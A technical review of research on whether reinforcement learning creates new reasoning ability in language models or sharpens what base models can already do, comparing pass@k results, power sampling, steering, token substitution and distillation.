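*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known comparison of this kind. For mathematics, it compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and Llama-3.1-8B with versions that another project had trained with GRPO straight from the base model. The comparison used six benchmarks, mostly with 128 attempts per problem, but with 1,024 on the small competition sets AIME24 and AMC23. The RL models scored higher with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, the largest base model scored about 9 points higher than its RL version at 128 attempts. Pairs trained on code and on mathematics with images gave similar curves, though their starting models had already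 been trained to follow instructions.

The same pattern holds for individual problems. Of the 30 problems in AIME24, the 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 at least once. Its RL version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a block of about 50 coding problems, the RL model solved 20, and the starting model solved 19 of those plus four others.

Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems, those with a success rate under 5%, to rule out lucky guesses. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound derivation for 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME24, after the researchers had filtered out problems that a model could guess without reasoning, it had one for five of six, and a seventh was too unclear to judge. The GSM8K result is reassuring, but the AIME24 check covers too few problems to show much about the benchmark where guessing is easiest.

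The researchers also gave the base models no worked examples in the prompt. This probably lowered their single-attempt scores and so exaggerated RL's gain, but it makes the base models' recovery at large k more impressive.

In a further experiment, the team did the RL themselves, training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH. They then tested it on 821 unseen Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500.

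| Qwen2.5-7B | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

After 150 steps, the RL model had lost less than a point on Omni-MATH at 256 attempts (k = 256) and was slightly ahead on MATH500. The team compared six RL algorithms in this set-up, and all six beat the base model on MATH500 at k = 256, by 0.2 to 1.2 points. Their statement that base models "consistently surpass" RL models at large k is therefore too strong.

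Most of the narrowing came later and looks much like overfitting. Between steps 150 and 450, accuracy rose by 16 points on the training problems and by 3 points on unseen problems. At 128 problems per step, the model had gone through the same 2,000 problems about 29 times by step 450. A larger and more varied training set might avoid much of the narrowing.

In theory, RL should never lower pass@k, because every right answer gains probability at the optimum that Korbak and colleagues derived. The drop more likely comes from how training works in practice. All problems share one set of weights, and a problem on which every attempt fails gives GRPO no training signal, so changes that help on other problems can wipe out the model's rare solutions to that one. Less varied output explains part of the drop. When Yue and colleagues raised the RL model's sampling temperature until its output was as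 varied as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's.

In the table, the base model solved 69.1% of Omni-MATH problems within 256 attempts, while GRPO's best single-attempt accuracy was 28.3%. The other algorithms did no better. RL had made reliable only part of what the base model could occasionally do, which leaves a lot of room for another method, or for better RL.

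The curve was different for distillation, where a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning stayed clearly above its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues conclude that a student can learn reasoning patterns from a stronger teacher, whereas current RL works with the patterns the base model already has.

### Longer runs on more kinds of problem

Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) came to the opposite conclusion about RL. In *ProRL*, they asked whether running RL for much longer gives more than sharpening. They claim in the abstract that it does, and that the base model can't reach the resulting strategies "even under extensive sampling".

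NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes how to keep a long reinforcement learning run going. The training set held about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following, compared with the 2,000 Yue and colleagues used. Long runs usually stall because the model's attempts become too alike, and GRPO learns only from differences within a group of attempts. NVIDIA's team countered this with a high sampling temperature, an update rule that let unlikely tokens gain more probability, and a small KL penalty. Over time the penalty began to block progress because it pulled the model back towards its starting point, so the team periodically made a recent copy of the model the new reference point and continued training. The training took about 16,000 GPU-hours.

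The two groups disagree about the penalty. Yue and colleagues found that adding a penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much worse. However, they used a coefficient ten times NVIDIA's and did not report moving the reference point, so the results may be compatible.

Single-attempt accuracy in the NVIDIA run rose by about 14% on mathematics and code and by 54.8% on logic puzzles. The puzzle gain is more interesting because the starting model had presumably had much less practice with puzzles. Some of that gain could come from formatting, since the puzzle prompts require the answer inside particular tags. A gain in single-attempt accuracy of any size is consistent with both accounts. The starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, had already learned from a far larger model's reasoning, so the run shows that RL can add a lot on top of distillation but provides little evidence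 about what the original base model could have written.

A cleaner test would check whether RL can teach a model a task known to be missing from its pretraining data. Researchers who start from Qwen or Llama can't run this test because they don't control what those models were pretrained on.

### Reinforcement learning on half-trained models

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, did have that control, because they pretrained their own model. It had 1 billion weights and read 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them mathematics. They didn't leave any task out of the corpus. They saved copies of the model along the way and tried to improve each copy in several ways:

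- **Direct RL:** GRPO on the unfinished base model, with a reward for the right final answer and a small one for format.
- **SFT:** training on one worked solution per problem.
- **SFT, then RL:** the usual sequence, with the same problems in both stages.

Each recipe was run until it stopped improving and then tested on GSM8K. The prompt included eight worked examples to make the comparison fair to the base models, so poor formatting is unlikely to explain much of the gain from RL.

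RL worked surprisingly early in pretraining. After 4 billion tokens, the base model solved about 2% of problems on the first attempt, and direct RL raised that to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens on, direct RL beat SFT on single attempts and matched the usual sequence of SFT followed by RL, although it used no worked solutions.

The early figure of 18% shows what RL can achieve at that stage with some luck. According to the companion blog post, *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), the researchers ran four random seeds on the earliest copies and reported the best result. In one failed run at 4 billion tokens, the training reward climbed just as it did in the successful run, but pass@1 on GSM8K barely moved and pass@32 fell. The problem went away by 10 billion tokens.

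The result most relevant to sharpening is how pass@1 and pass@32 changed during training. In the usual sequence, SFT raised both, and RL then raised pass@1 further but slightly lowered pass@32, which is the pattern Yue and colleagues describe. When Bansal and colleagues applied RL directly to the same copy of the model, without SFT, both measures rose. They suggest that after SFT the model has already seen solutions to the same questions, so RL mostly refines those solutions, whereas without SFT the model has to find its own.

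This makes it hard to argue that RL only sharpens abilities the base model already has. The two recipes used the same algorithm and questions and started from the same copy of the model, but only one narrowed the model's range. Whatever its cause, the narrowing depends on the state of the model when RL begins.

But SFT can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues' mathematics models had also gone straight from base model to RL, and they still narrowed. The most obvious difference is the range of k. Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts, and many of the base models in the earlier study needed more than that to catch up, so the curves might still cross at a higher k. Qwen base models might also behave as if they had already been through SFT, if their pretraining data included problems like the test questions, as Morris and colleagues suspect. And a half-trained model with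 1 billion weights has far more easy problems left to learn. A rise in pass@32 from a very low start shows that RL did more than make the model better at what it could already do fairly often, but the base model might still have found the same solutions in a few thousand attempts.

On MATH, which has harder problems, direct RL at first raised scores by 5 to 10% but did not match SFT. Pretraining a model four times as large on the same text produced a better base model, but RL improved it no more than the smaller one. Keeping the small model and adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to its pretraining made RL's gain much larger, enough to match SFT. Across all these models, the base model's pass@k was a good predictor of its score after RL. RL fairly clearly achieved more when pretraining included more mathematics, but the experiment never removed mathematics entirely, so it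 isn't a clean test of whether RL can teach a task absent from pretraining.

Worked solutions from outside could also widen the model's range if there were enough of them. With about 23 different solutions per problem, SFT alone beat direct RL on pass@8 and pass@32. However, few fields have such data, and SFT lowered scores on six benchmarks outside mathematics by 4 to 8 points on average, while RL left them almost unchanged. Averaging an RL update and an SFT update at every step gave the best pass@32 of any recipe with one solution per problem, but lowered pass@1.

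### Steering a base model at a few points

If an ability is latent in the base model, a little guidance at the right moment should bring it out. *Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) tested this without training the large model. The base model generates the text, but whenever the probability of its most likely next token falls below a threshold, such as 0.4, a much smaller chat-trained model supplies the next word and the base model continues from there.

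When the Llama-2-70b base model was uncertain, giving its most likely token a probability under 0.1, the chat-trained version had a different top token more than 90% of the time. The words the small model inserts are mostly openings and transitions. When asked how many slices of apple three people ate in total, if each ate one more than the last, the base model alone answered 3. After the small model supplied a few words to start a step-by-step solution, the base model added 1, 2 and 3 and got 6.

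On GSM8K, the large base model scored 10.0% alone and the small chat model scored 25.5%. Together they scored 46.2%, close to the 48.5% scored by the large model's chat version. Nudging therefore recovered 94% of the gain from chat training while replacing about a tenth of the tokens. Using a larger chat model as the guide helped very little, but using a larger base model helped a lot.

These numbers are less dramatic than they look, because three worked examples in the prompt took the same base model to 47.3% with no second model involved. On this benchmark, then, most of the gain came from cueing the model to reason in steps before answering. The method also did worse with the newer Llama-3 family. The Llama-3-70b base model scored 39.7%, the small Llama-3 chat model 73.3%, and the pair 68.5%, which is lower than the small model alone. Fei and colleagues point out that Meta had trained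 the Llama-3 chat models specifically for mathematics, code and reasoning. Nudging seems to work best when post-training has mainly changed style and format. None of these guide models had been trained with the kind of automatically checked RL that produced the reasoning models.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, combined reasoning models with base models. They sorted each reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 types of step, such as checking a result, backtracking or setting a subgoal. For each type, they looked for a direction that, when added to the base model's internal activations, makes it produce that type of step. The base model writes the text. Wherever the two models disagree about the next token, the system uses the reasoning model's activations to determine which type of step is due and adds the matching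 direction to the base model's activations.

For four models trained with RL, steering only 5 to 12% of tokens recovered about 76% of the gap between base and reasoning model on three mathematics benchmarks. For four models trained by distillation, steering recovered 11%. Venhoff and colleagues infer that RL mainly teaches a model when to use steps it can already carry out, while distillation adds new ones. This agrees with the distillation curve that Yue and colleagues found by a different method. All four RL models came from one project, Open-Reasoner-Zero, so other RL recipes might give different results.

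The 76% figure is the best evidence so far that RL's gain in mathematics was mostly latent in the base model, but the system still depends on RL. It needs the finished reasoning model running alongside to choose when to apply the directions, and the researchers also used that model's output to find them. If RL teaches this timing, an alternative to RL would need another source for it.

### Finding a solution that is already there

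On short mathematics problems, a base model can produce many of the solutions that RL makes reliable, usually within tens or hundreds of attempts. Another method could in principle extract these solutions, but it would have to tell them from the wrong ones without an answer key. For a problem with a 1% success rate, 256 attempts would contain two or three right answers and about 253 wrong ones. RL needs an answer checker during training, but the trained model answers new questions without one.

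On long tasks, failures compound from step to step, so sampling from the base model may not find a solution. A base model that gets each of ten independent steps right 30% of the time completes the whole task about once in 170,000 attempts. If RL raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the model completes the task about 60% of the time. The base model could already do every step, but for practical purposes it could not complete the task. The distinction between sharpening and a new ability hardly matters to someone who needs the task done. An alternative to RL would have to improve the individual steps, because sampling until a run succeeds would take far too long.

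An extraction method needs a substitute for the checker, and the base model's own probabilities are one candidate. For two AIME problems, Yue and colleagues measured the probability that the base model assigned to 16 answers from its RL-trained version. These answers were about as probable as the more likely of the base model's own answers. Two problems are very little evidence, but if good answers tend to be those to which a base model already assigns high probability, then favouring probable answers, as sampling from the power distribution does, could recover some of RL's gain without a checker.

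## Can better sampling from a base model match reinforcement learning?

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, sampled from a base model's power distribution, using the model's own probabilities in place of a checker and leaving its weights unchanged. Their scores on competition mathematics came within four points of GRPO's. Other groups soon made the sampling much faster. Two papers from October 2026 then reported that the method adds little on harder problems and probably doesn't work for the reason Karan and Du gave.

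### Raising whole answers to a power

If the base model gives a whole answer x the probability p(x), the power distribution gives it

p(x)^α / Z

where α is a number above 1 and Z is the sum of p(x)^α over every possible answer. An answer that is twice as likely as another under the base model becomes 16 times as likely at α = 4. With α = 1 nothing changes, and as α grows without limit only the single most likely answer survives.

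Turning down the sampling temperature looks like the same operation. At temperature 1/α, the sampler raises each next-token probability to the power α and rescales, one token at a time. The results differ because the rescaling happens at every token instead of once for the whole answer. Karan and Du make the point with two-token answers. Suppose a model writes ab 44% of the time, ba 28%, bb 28% and aa never. With α = 2, the weights on the first token are:

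- **Power distribution:** a gets 0.44² = 0.194, and b gets 0.28² + 0.28² = 0.157.
- **Low temperature:** a gets 0.44² = 0.194, and b gets (0.28 + 0.28)² = 0.314.

The power distribution picks *a* as the first token 55% of the time, compared with 38% for low-temperature sampling. The power distribution weights each first token by raising the probability of every continuation to a power and then adding the results, while low temperature adds the probabilities first and then raises the sum to that power. Low temperature therefore favours *b*, which has more total probability but leads to two mediocre answers, over *a*, which leads to the best one.

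*Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example closer to reasoning. A model plans 40% of the time and guesses 60% of the time. Planning leads to the right answer 95% of the time and guessing 55%, so the model is right 71% of the time. At α = 4, low-temperature sampling makes the model guess 83% of the time and raises accuracy to about 74%. Sampling from the power distribution at the same α makes it guess 45% of the time and raises accuracy to 86%.

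Power sampling can also make a model less accurate. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, split evenly among six different derivations, and gives the same wrong response, word for word, the other 40%. Power sampling with α = 4 would give the wrong response 98% of the probability, while taking the most common final answer among many ordinary samples would get the question right. Whether power sampling helps depends on whether a model's most likely individual responses tend to be correct, which cannot be determined from the mathematics alone.

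### Revising an answer at random points

Nobody can compute Z for answers hundreds of tokens long. Karan and Du avoid it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a method from 1953 that needs only the ratio between two answers' probabilities, in which Z cancels. Their version builds the answer in blocks:

1. Write the next 192 tokens at temperature 1/4.
2. Pick a random position anywhere in the answer so far, discard everything after it and write a new ending.
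3. Keep the new version with probability min(1, r), and otherwise go back to the old one. Here r = (p(new)/p(old))^α × q(old)/q(new), where q is the probability of proposing that ending.
4. Do steps 2 and 3 ten times, then move on to the next block.

The factor with q corrects for some endings being more likely to be proposed than others. If the proposals came from the base model at its normal temperature, r would simplify to (p(new)/p(old))^(α − 1). At α = 4, the sampler would then always accept an ending twice as likely as the old one, and would accept an ending half as likely one time in eight. Accepting some less likely endings keeps the sampler from getting stuck. With enough repetitions, the answers would follow the power distribution exactly, but ten per block may be far too few.

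If N is the number of revisions per block, B the block length and T the length of the answer, the sampler generates about

N × T² / (4B)

tokens. Answers on MATH500 averaged 679 tokens, which makes 8.84 times as many tokens as writing the answer once. This estimate leaves out the first draft and some rounding. A fuller formula from Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-SMC*, puts the multiple at about 12 for the same settings.

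Because of the square in the formula, long reasoning takes much more compute. At 10,000 tokens, which Ord took as the typical length of a reasoning model's attempt, Karan and Du's estimate rises to 130 times the compute needed for a single answer. The revisions also have to happen one after another, so extra hardware does little to shorten the wait.

### How close the scores came

Karan and Du compared their sampler with models trained with GRPO on the MATH training problems. They tested on MATH500, HumanEval (164 short Python programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond.

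| Model and benchmark | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
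| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, GPQA | 27.3% | 29.3% | 36.4% | 35.9% |

In the first row, power sampling recovered (74.8 − 49.6) / (78.5 − 49.6), or 87%, of GRPO's gain. Low temperature alone recovered 67% and adds no computation, so most of power sampling's gain comes from a setting that every user of a language model can already change. GRPO's lead over low-temperature sampling is 9.5 points, and power sampling closed 61% of it. On the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, it closed 70%.

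The HumanEval rows overstate the method's advantage. The GRPO models had trained only on mathematics, so beating them at programming is weak evidence about RL that trains on code. The base scores also look doubtful, because Karan and Du list identical HumanEval and GPQA figures for two Qwen models. Azizi and colleagues measured 64.0% for Qwen2.5-7B on HumanEval under ordinary sampling, almost double the figure in the table. In their tests, power sampling raised the score to 76.2%, a gain of 12 points compared with 29 in the table.

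Phi-3.5 is not a fair test of RL. GRPO raised its MATH500 score by 0.6 points and lowered its HumanEval score by 8 points, so this training run mostly failed. In one example from Karan and Du, the task is to keep the strings that start with a given prefix, but the GRPO model's code looks for the prefix written twice. A recovery rate computed from the 0.6-point MATH500 gain would be 1,800%. Phi-3.5-mini-instruct also isn't a base model, because Microsoft had already trained it to follow instructions.

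Power sampling had two advantages over GRPO that single-attempt scores don't measure. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its pass@k stayed above GRPO's for every k greater than 1 and matched the base model's at large k, so it avoided the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found after RL. It also needs no checker, so it can run on tasks that have none. Karan and Du tried it on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares answers to everyday requests with those of a reference model. Power sampling raised Qwen2.5-7B's win rate from 7.1% to 8.6%, while GRPO raised it to 7.6%. These differences are small and come from one automated judge, and on Phi-3.5 plain low-temperature sampling did slightly better than power sampling.

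### Faster samplers

Most of the follow-up work in 2026 tried to get the same scores in less time. Ji and colleagues removed the revisions altogether. They proved that the power distribution's next-token probabilities are the low-temperature ones multiplied by a look-ahead factor:

weight of a token = p(token)^α × ζ(token)

where ζ is the sum of p^α over everything that could follow that token. In the two-token example, ζ is 1 after a, because b always follows, and 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 after b. Multiplying the low-temperature weights by these factors gives 0.194 and 0.157, as it should. For a real model, the method takes the eight most likely candidates, writes eight short continuations of each and estimates ζ from their probabilities. In the slowest case, this cut the time per problem from 2.5 minutes to 13 seconds.

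Azizi and colleagues' sampler instead generates many answers in parallel. Each answer has a weight that falls when the model is unsure of the next token. From time to time the sampler drops answers with low weights and copies those with high ones, and at the end it draws one of the remaining answers. On MATH500 it took about 1.5 to 1.6 times as long as ordinary generation, compared with 18 to 28 times for Metropolis–Hastings. These figures measure only waiting time, and total computation still grows with the number of parallel answers. A busy service has to pay for all of that computation because it could have used the same chips for other customers.

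Two groups kept the revisions but chose more carefully where each one starts. A model may choose induction in the first 20 tokens of a proof and spend the next 600 working out the details. A random cut then falls in those first 20 tokens only about 3% of the time, so most revisions only reword the details. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points*, cut where the model's uncertainty about the next token suddenly rises, which they take as a sign of a real choice. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, also skip any block in which the model was confident throughout. Their sampler ran up to 12.6 times faster than Metropolis–Hastings on the same software.

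On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the results from these papers line up as follows.

| Method | Score | Share of GRPO's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely of 32 answers (Ji and colleagues) | 68.4% | 65% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 67% |
| Metropolis–Hastings (Karan and Du) | 74.8% | 87% |
| Look-ahead factor (Ji and colleagues) | 75.8% | 91% |
| Uncertainty-guided revisions (Guo and colleagues) | 75.8% | 91% |
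| Parallel weighted answers (Azizi and colleagues) | 76.1% | 92% |
| GRPO | 78.5% | 100% |
| Majority vote over 16 answers (Ji and colleagues) | 78.9% | 101% |

With 500 problems, a score near 75% has a standard error of about two points, so the table gives no reason to prefer one power sampler to another. Guo and colleagues also report their best score from four threshold settings, which raises their figure a little.

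The last row weakens the case for all of these methods, because majority voting matched GRPO here without using the power distribution. It samples 16 answers in the ordinary way and returns the most common result. On Qwen2.5-7B it did less well, scoring 67.0% against 70.8% for the look-ahead sampler, and it only works when answers are short enough to compare. But it is older, simpler and easy to run in parallel, and Karan and Du did not include it in their comparison.

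Ji and colleagues also ran their sampler on a version of DeepSeek-Math-7B that had already been through RL. The sampler raised the MATH500 score of the model before RL from 36.2% to 46.4%, which is 78% of the way to the RL version's 49.2%, but added only one point to the RL version. On HumanEval, the gains were 7.2 points before RL and 2.5 after, while on GPQA both versions gained 3.1. Low-temperature sampling lowered the RL version's MATH500 score to 41.2%. These results are what one would expect if RL and power sampling change the model's answers in much the same way. Power sampling therefore probably has little to offer the leading commercial models, all of which have had a great deal of RL.

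### Sampling or selecting

Talwar and colleagues concluded that, with any realistic amount of compute, these methods do not actually sample from the power distribution.

Over 400 Metropolis–Hastings revisions, the sampler stopped exploring as α rose and accepted almost nothing except likelier text. In the look-ahead method, the natural-log probabilities of two continuations can differ by hundreds, so the likeliest continuation dominates the average used to estimate ζ. In the parallel method, the effective number of answers fell from 64 to about 8 within 64 tokens of each round of copying, and by the end all the answers descended from only six distinct openings. Changing α from 1.5 to 4 barely altered how likely the parallel method's answers were, although the likelihood of true samples from the power distribution would change a lot.

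If the samplers mostly keep likely text and discard the rest, a cruder method should work as well. Talwar and colleagues generated 16 answers in parallel at low temperature. Every 64 tokens, they kept the four most likely and copied them to get back to 16. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, low-temperature sampling alone scored 63.1%, this method 70.0%, and Azizi and colleagues' sampler 70.6%. The cruder method thus achieved 92% of the sampler's gain. Generating 16 complete answers and picking the one with the highest average probability per token scored 67.2%, about half of the gain. Picking by total probability scored 62.6%, no better than low-temperature sampling alone, because shorter answers tend to have higher total probability.

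The pattern was similar on the other two models tested, both of which had received instruction training. On GPQA, none of these methods clearly beat low-temperature sampling on any of the three models. *Decoupled Marginal Sharpening for Training-Free Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) describes another sampler and repeats an earlier finding that the benefit of choosing likelier answers varies with the model and the task.

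The comparison covers only one of the three samplers, so the case against the other two rests on the diagnostics rather than scores. The crude method also closely resembles the sampler it matched, but uses a fixed rule instead of a weighted draw. Zhou and colleagues report that their sampler usually beat ordinary best-of-N, even when best-of-N could use at least as many tokens. The two results are compatible, because Talwar and colleagues also found that choosing among finished answers fell short on MATH500 and that repeated pruning during generation closed most of the gap. The benefit seems to come from discarding unlikely text before the model has continued it for hundreds of tokens.

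Whether the sampler reaches its theoretical target hardly matters to someone who only wants better answers, and its failure to do so may even help. Every extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below 1, so the power distribution favors short answers. If each token has a probability of about 0.9, an answer of 100 tokens is 38,000 times as likely as one of 200, and raising the probabilities to the power α = 4 increases that ratio to about 2 × 10¹⁸. When Talwar and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model to match the power distribution more closely, its answers became uselessly short.

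But the diagnosis does weaken the argument for the method. Karan and Du reasoned that the look-ahead built into the power distribution gives a base model something like planning. If simple pruning gets nearly the same score, there is little evidence that planning caused the gain, and no reason to expect a more exact sampler to do better.

### Harder problems

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested power sampling on AIME, whose problems are much harder than most in MATH500. For comparison, they trained RL models with GRPO directly from Qwen3 base models, using about 17,000 mathematics problems. They first removed any problem that also appeared in the 2022 or 2023 AIME. All methods could generate up to 8,192 tokens.

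| Model and test | Greedy | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 16.7% | 10.0% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 13.3% | 9.6% | 13.8% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 23.3% | 20.8% | 20.4% | 26.3% |

Power sampling never meaningfully beat greedy decoding, and it scored lower in three of the four rows. Each test has only 30 problems and greedy decoding got a single run, so one problem changes its score by 3.3 points. The gap to RL is 6 to 14 points in every row, which is harder to attribute to chance. On the full set of 120 problems from 2022 to 2025, Zhang and colleagues ran only a restricted version of the sampler, which revised the answer just at positions where they expected RL to matter. It scored 9.8%, compared with 10.0% for ordinary sampling and 19.3% for RL.

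Power sampling's longer AIME responses also more often lacked a final answer (22.4%, compared with 12.2% under ordinary sampling) or ended in repetition (13.1%, compared with 6.7%). Repetitive text is very predictable, so a method that selects for likely text will tend to keep it.

Zhang and colleagues found that power sampling improved results on MATH500, but it recovered only 18% of RL's gain on Qwen3-4B, 19% on Qwen3-8B and 27% on Llama-3.2-3B. The equivalent figure for Karan and Du was 87%. Much of the difference comes from the baseline. Zhang and colleagues sampled the base model at temperature 0.6 and excluded the least likely tokens, so their baseline already included part of the benefit of low temperature. Their Qwen3-4B base model started at 71.1%, and the RL they compared it with was strong, reaching 84.4%.

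Their set-up may also have disadvantaged the sampler. They kept Karan and Du's 16 blocks and ten revisions per block but allowed answers almost three times as long, so each block grew to about 512 tokens and each stretch of text got fewer revisions. Karan and Du had warned that larger blocks need more revisions. Zhou and colleagues, whose sampler focuses revisions on the important choices, report beating both ordinary sampling and RL-trained models on several benchmarks, including the 2026 AIME. The two groups used different samplers and different RL models, and nobody has yet compared both samplers with the same well-trained RL model. For now, power sampling appears to come close to a modest RL run on MATH500, but its value on competition problems is in doubt.

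### Borrowing tokens from the RL model

Zhang and colleagues then asked where RL's gain on AIME was coming from. They ran the 4-billion-weight base model and its RL version side by side, comparing the two models' most likely next tokens at each step. If the tokens matched, they sampled from the base model as usual; otherwise, they used the RL model's token.

The base and RL models disagreed at only about 4% of positions, yet using the RL model's tokens at those positions raised the base model's accuracy on the 120 problems from 10.0% to 18.4%. This is 90.5% of RL's gain (95% interval 77% to 109%). The substituted tokens also changed the text that followed them. Answers grew from about 3,200 tokens to 6,200, nearly as long as the RL model's, although the base model still wrote 96% of the text. On MATH500, the same procedure recovered between 87% and 107% of the gain for three pairs of models.

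All 1,920 of the combined system's answers began with "Alright", because the RL model nearly always opens that way. So the researchers tried forcing the base model to begin with that word and then let it write the rest of the answer without intervention.

| What the base model was given | Accuracy | Share of RL's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0% | 0% |
| The opening "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
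| "Alright", then its own top token wherever the two models disagree | 14.7% | 51% |
| The RL model's token wherever the two models disagree | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| RL model alone | 19.3% | 100% |

One opening word recovered a third of the gain, which is striking, but the result is fragile. The opening "Alright, I" recovered only 17%, and the base model's score varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% from run to run. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that traces the effect to Qwen3's training data, where "Alright" apparently introduces long worked solutions. If so, other models would need different openings, and some may have none that work. A developer could look for one by trying candidates on problems with known answers. This would take very little compute, and any improvement would count as a non-RL gain because no weights would change.

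The rest of the gain is much harder to get that way. The RL model often writes "Wait" before checking a step. A simple rule can insert the word in similar places, but this helps only if there is something to check. Zhang and colleagues tried several such rules, and every rule that forced in a word made the base model worse. Forcing "Wait" whenever a new heading followed a formula cut accuracy to 4.5%, and forcing it after an "Alright" opening cut it to 0.3%.

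The useful replacements don't look special either. In 38 correct answers to problems that the base model had failed on all 16 attempts, three quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording, and only 2.6% were openings or words like "Wait". Replacing 4% of a 6,200-token answer means changing about 250 tokens, which is more than the "few decisions" in the paper's subtitle suggests. Even with only two sensible choices at each of those places, there would be around 10⁷⁵ combinations. Some of the changes surely don't matter, but the experiment doesn't show which ones.

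The 90.5% therefore does not show an alternative to RL. The system used the finished RL model at every step, both to find the places and to supply the words. The figure measures how small a difference RL made between the two models, much as the 13-number experiment by Morris and colleagues did for the weights.

Finding the positions where RL most changes the base model's predictions looks feasible without RL, because the base model's uncertainty already ranks them fairly well. The samplers of Zhou and of Guo use the same signal. Choosing the tokens is harder. After the "Alright" opening, the RL model's tokens added 5.2 points, while the base model's top-ranked tokens at the same positions added 1.5. Wherever the two models disagree, the base model by definition ranks the RL model's token second or lower, and a low temperature makes that token even less likely. Power sampling could still choose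 it if it led to a more likely answer overall, but on AIME the samplers that Zhang and colleagues tried were far less accurate than RL.

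## Can a model be trained to the same behaviour without reinforcement learning?

Power sampling struggled on AIME because a base model rarely gives high probability to the tokens that an RL-trained model would choose. A model can also learn to produce those tokens by imitating text that contains them. Developers fine-tune a "student" model on a stronger model's written reasoning, or have the stronger model score every token the student writes. A less common method is to label training data by quality, then prompt the trained model with the best label. Imitation has often beaten direct RL on the same small model, in one case with a tenth of the compute, but in nearly every such case the stronger model had been trained with RL.

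### Learning from a reasoning model's solutions

DeepSeek made the best-known comparison while developing R1. Starting from the base model Qwen2.5-32B, its researchers ran more than 10,000 steps of RL on mathematics, code and science problems. They also trained a Qwen model of the same size by SFT alone, on 800,000 samples that they had generated with R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives these single-attempt scores:

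| Benchmark | 32B model after RL | 32B model after imitating R1 | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% |

Imitation outscored reinforcement learning on every test and brought the student to within 3 to 9 points of a teacher about 20 times its size. On AIME, it also scored higher under majority voting over 64 attempts (83.3% to 60.0%), so greater reliability alone can't explain its advantage.

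How much imitation outperforms RL depends on the teacher and on the quality of the RL run. DeepSeek's gap averaged 13 points over the four tests. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) cites a similar comparison by the French company Mistral, whose 24-billion-weight model averaged 60.7% after imitation and 58.9% after RL alone.

Fine-tuning on very few examples can have a large effect. Early in 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues used 1,000 for their model s1. Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, used 20. They had QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, write 512 solutions to each of 50 hard competition problems, and kept one correct solution per problem. After fine-tuning on 20 of these, Qwen2.5-32B solved 17.1% of 256 problems from recent competitions, compared with 11.7% for a mathematics model more than twice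 its size that had not learned to reason at length. Twenty solutions contain little new mathematics, so Du and colleagues infer that the examples changed how the model approached problems. The same method failed on models with 7 and 14 billion weights, which suggests that the base model has to be fairly strong.

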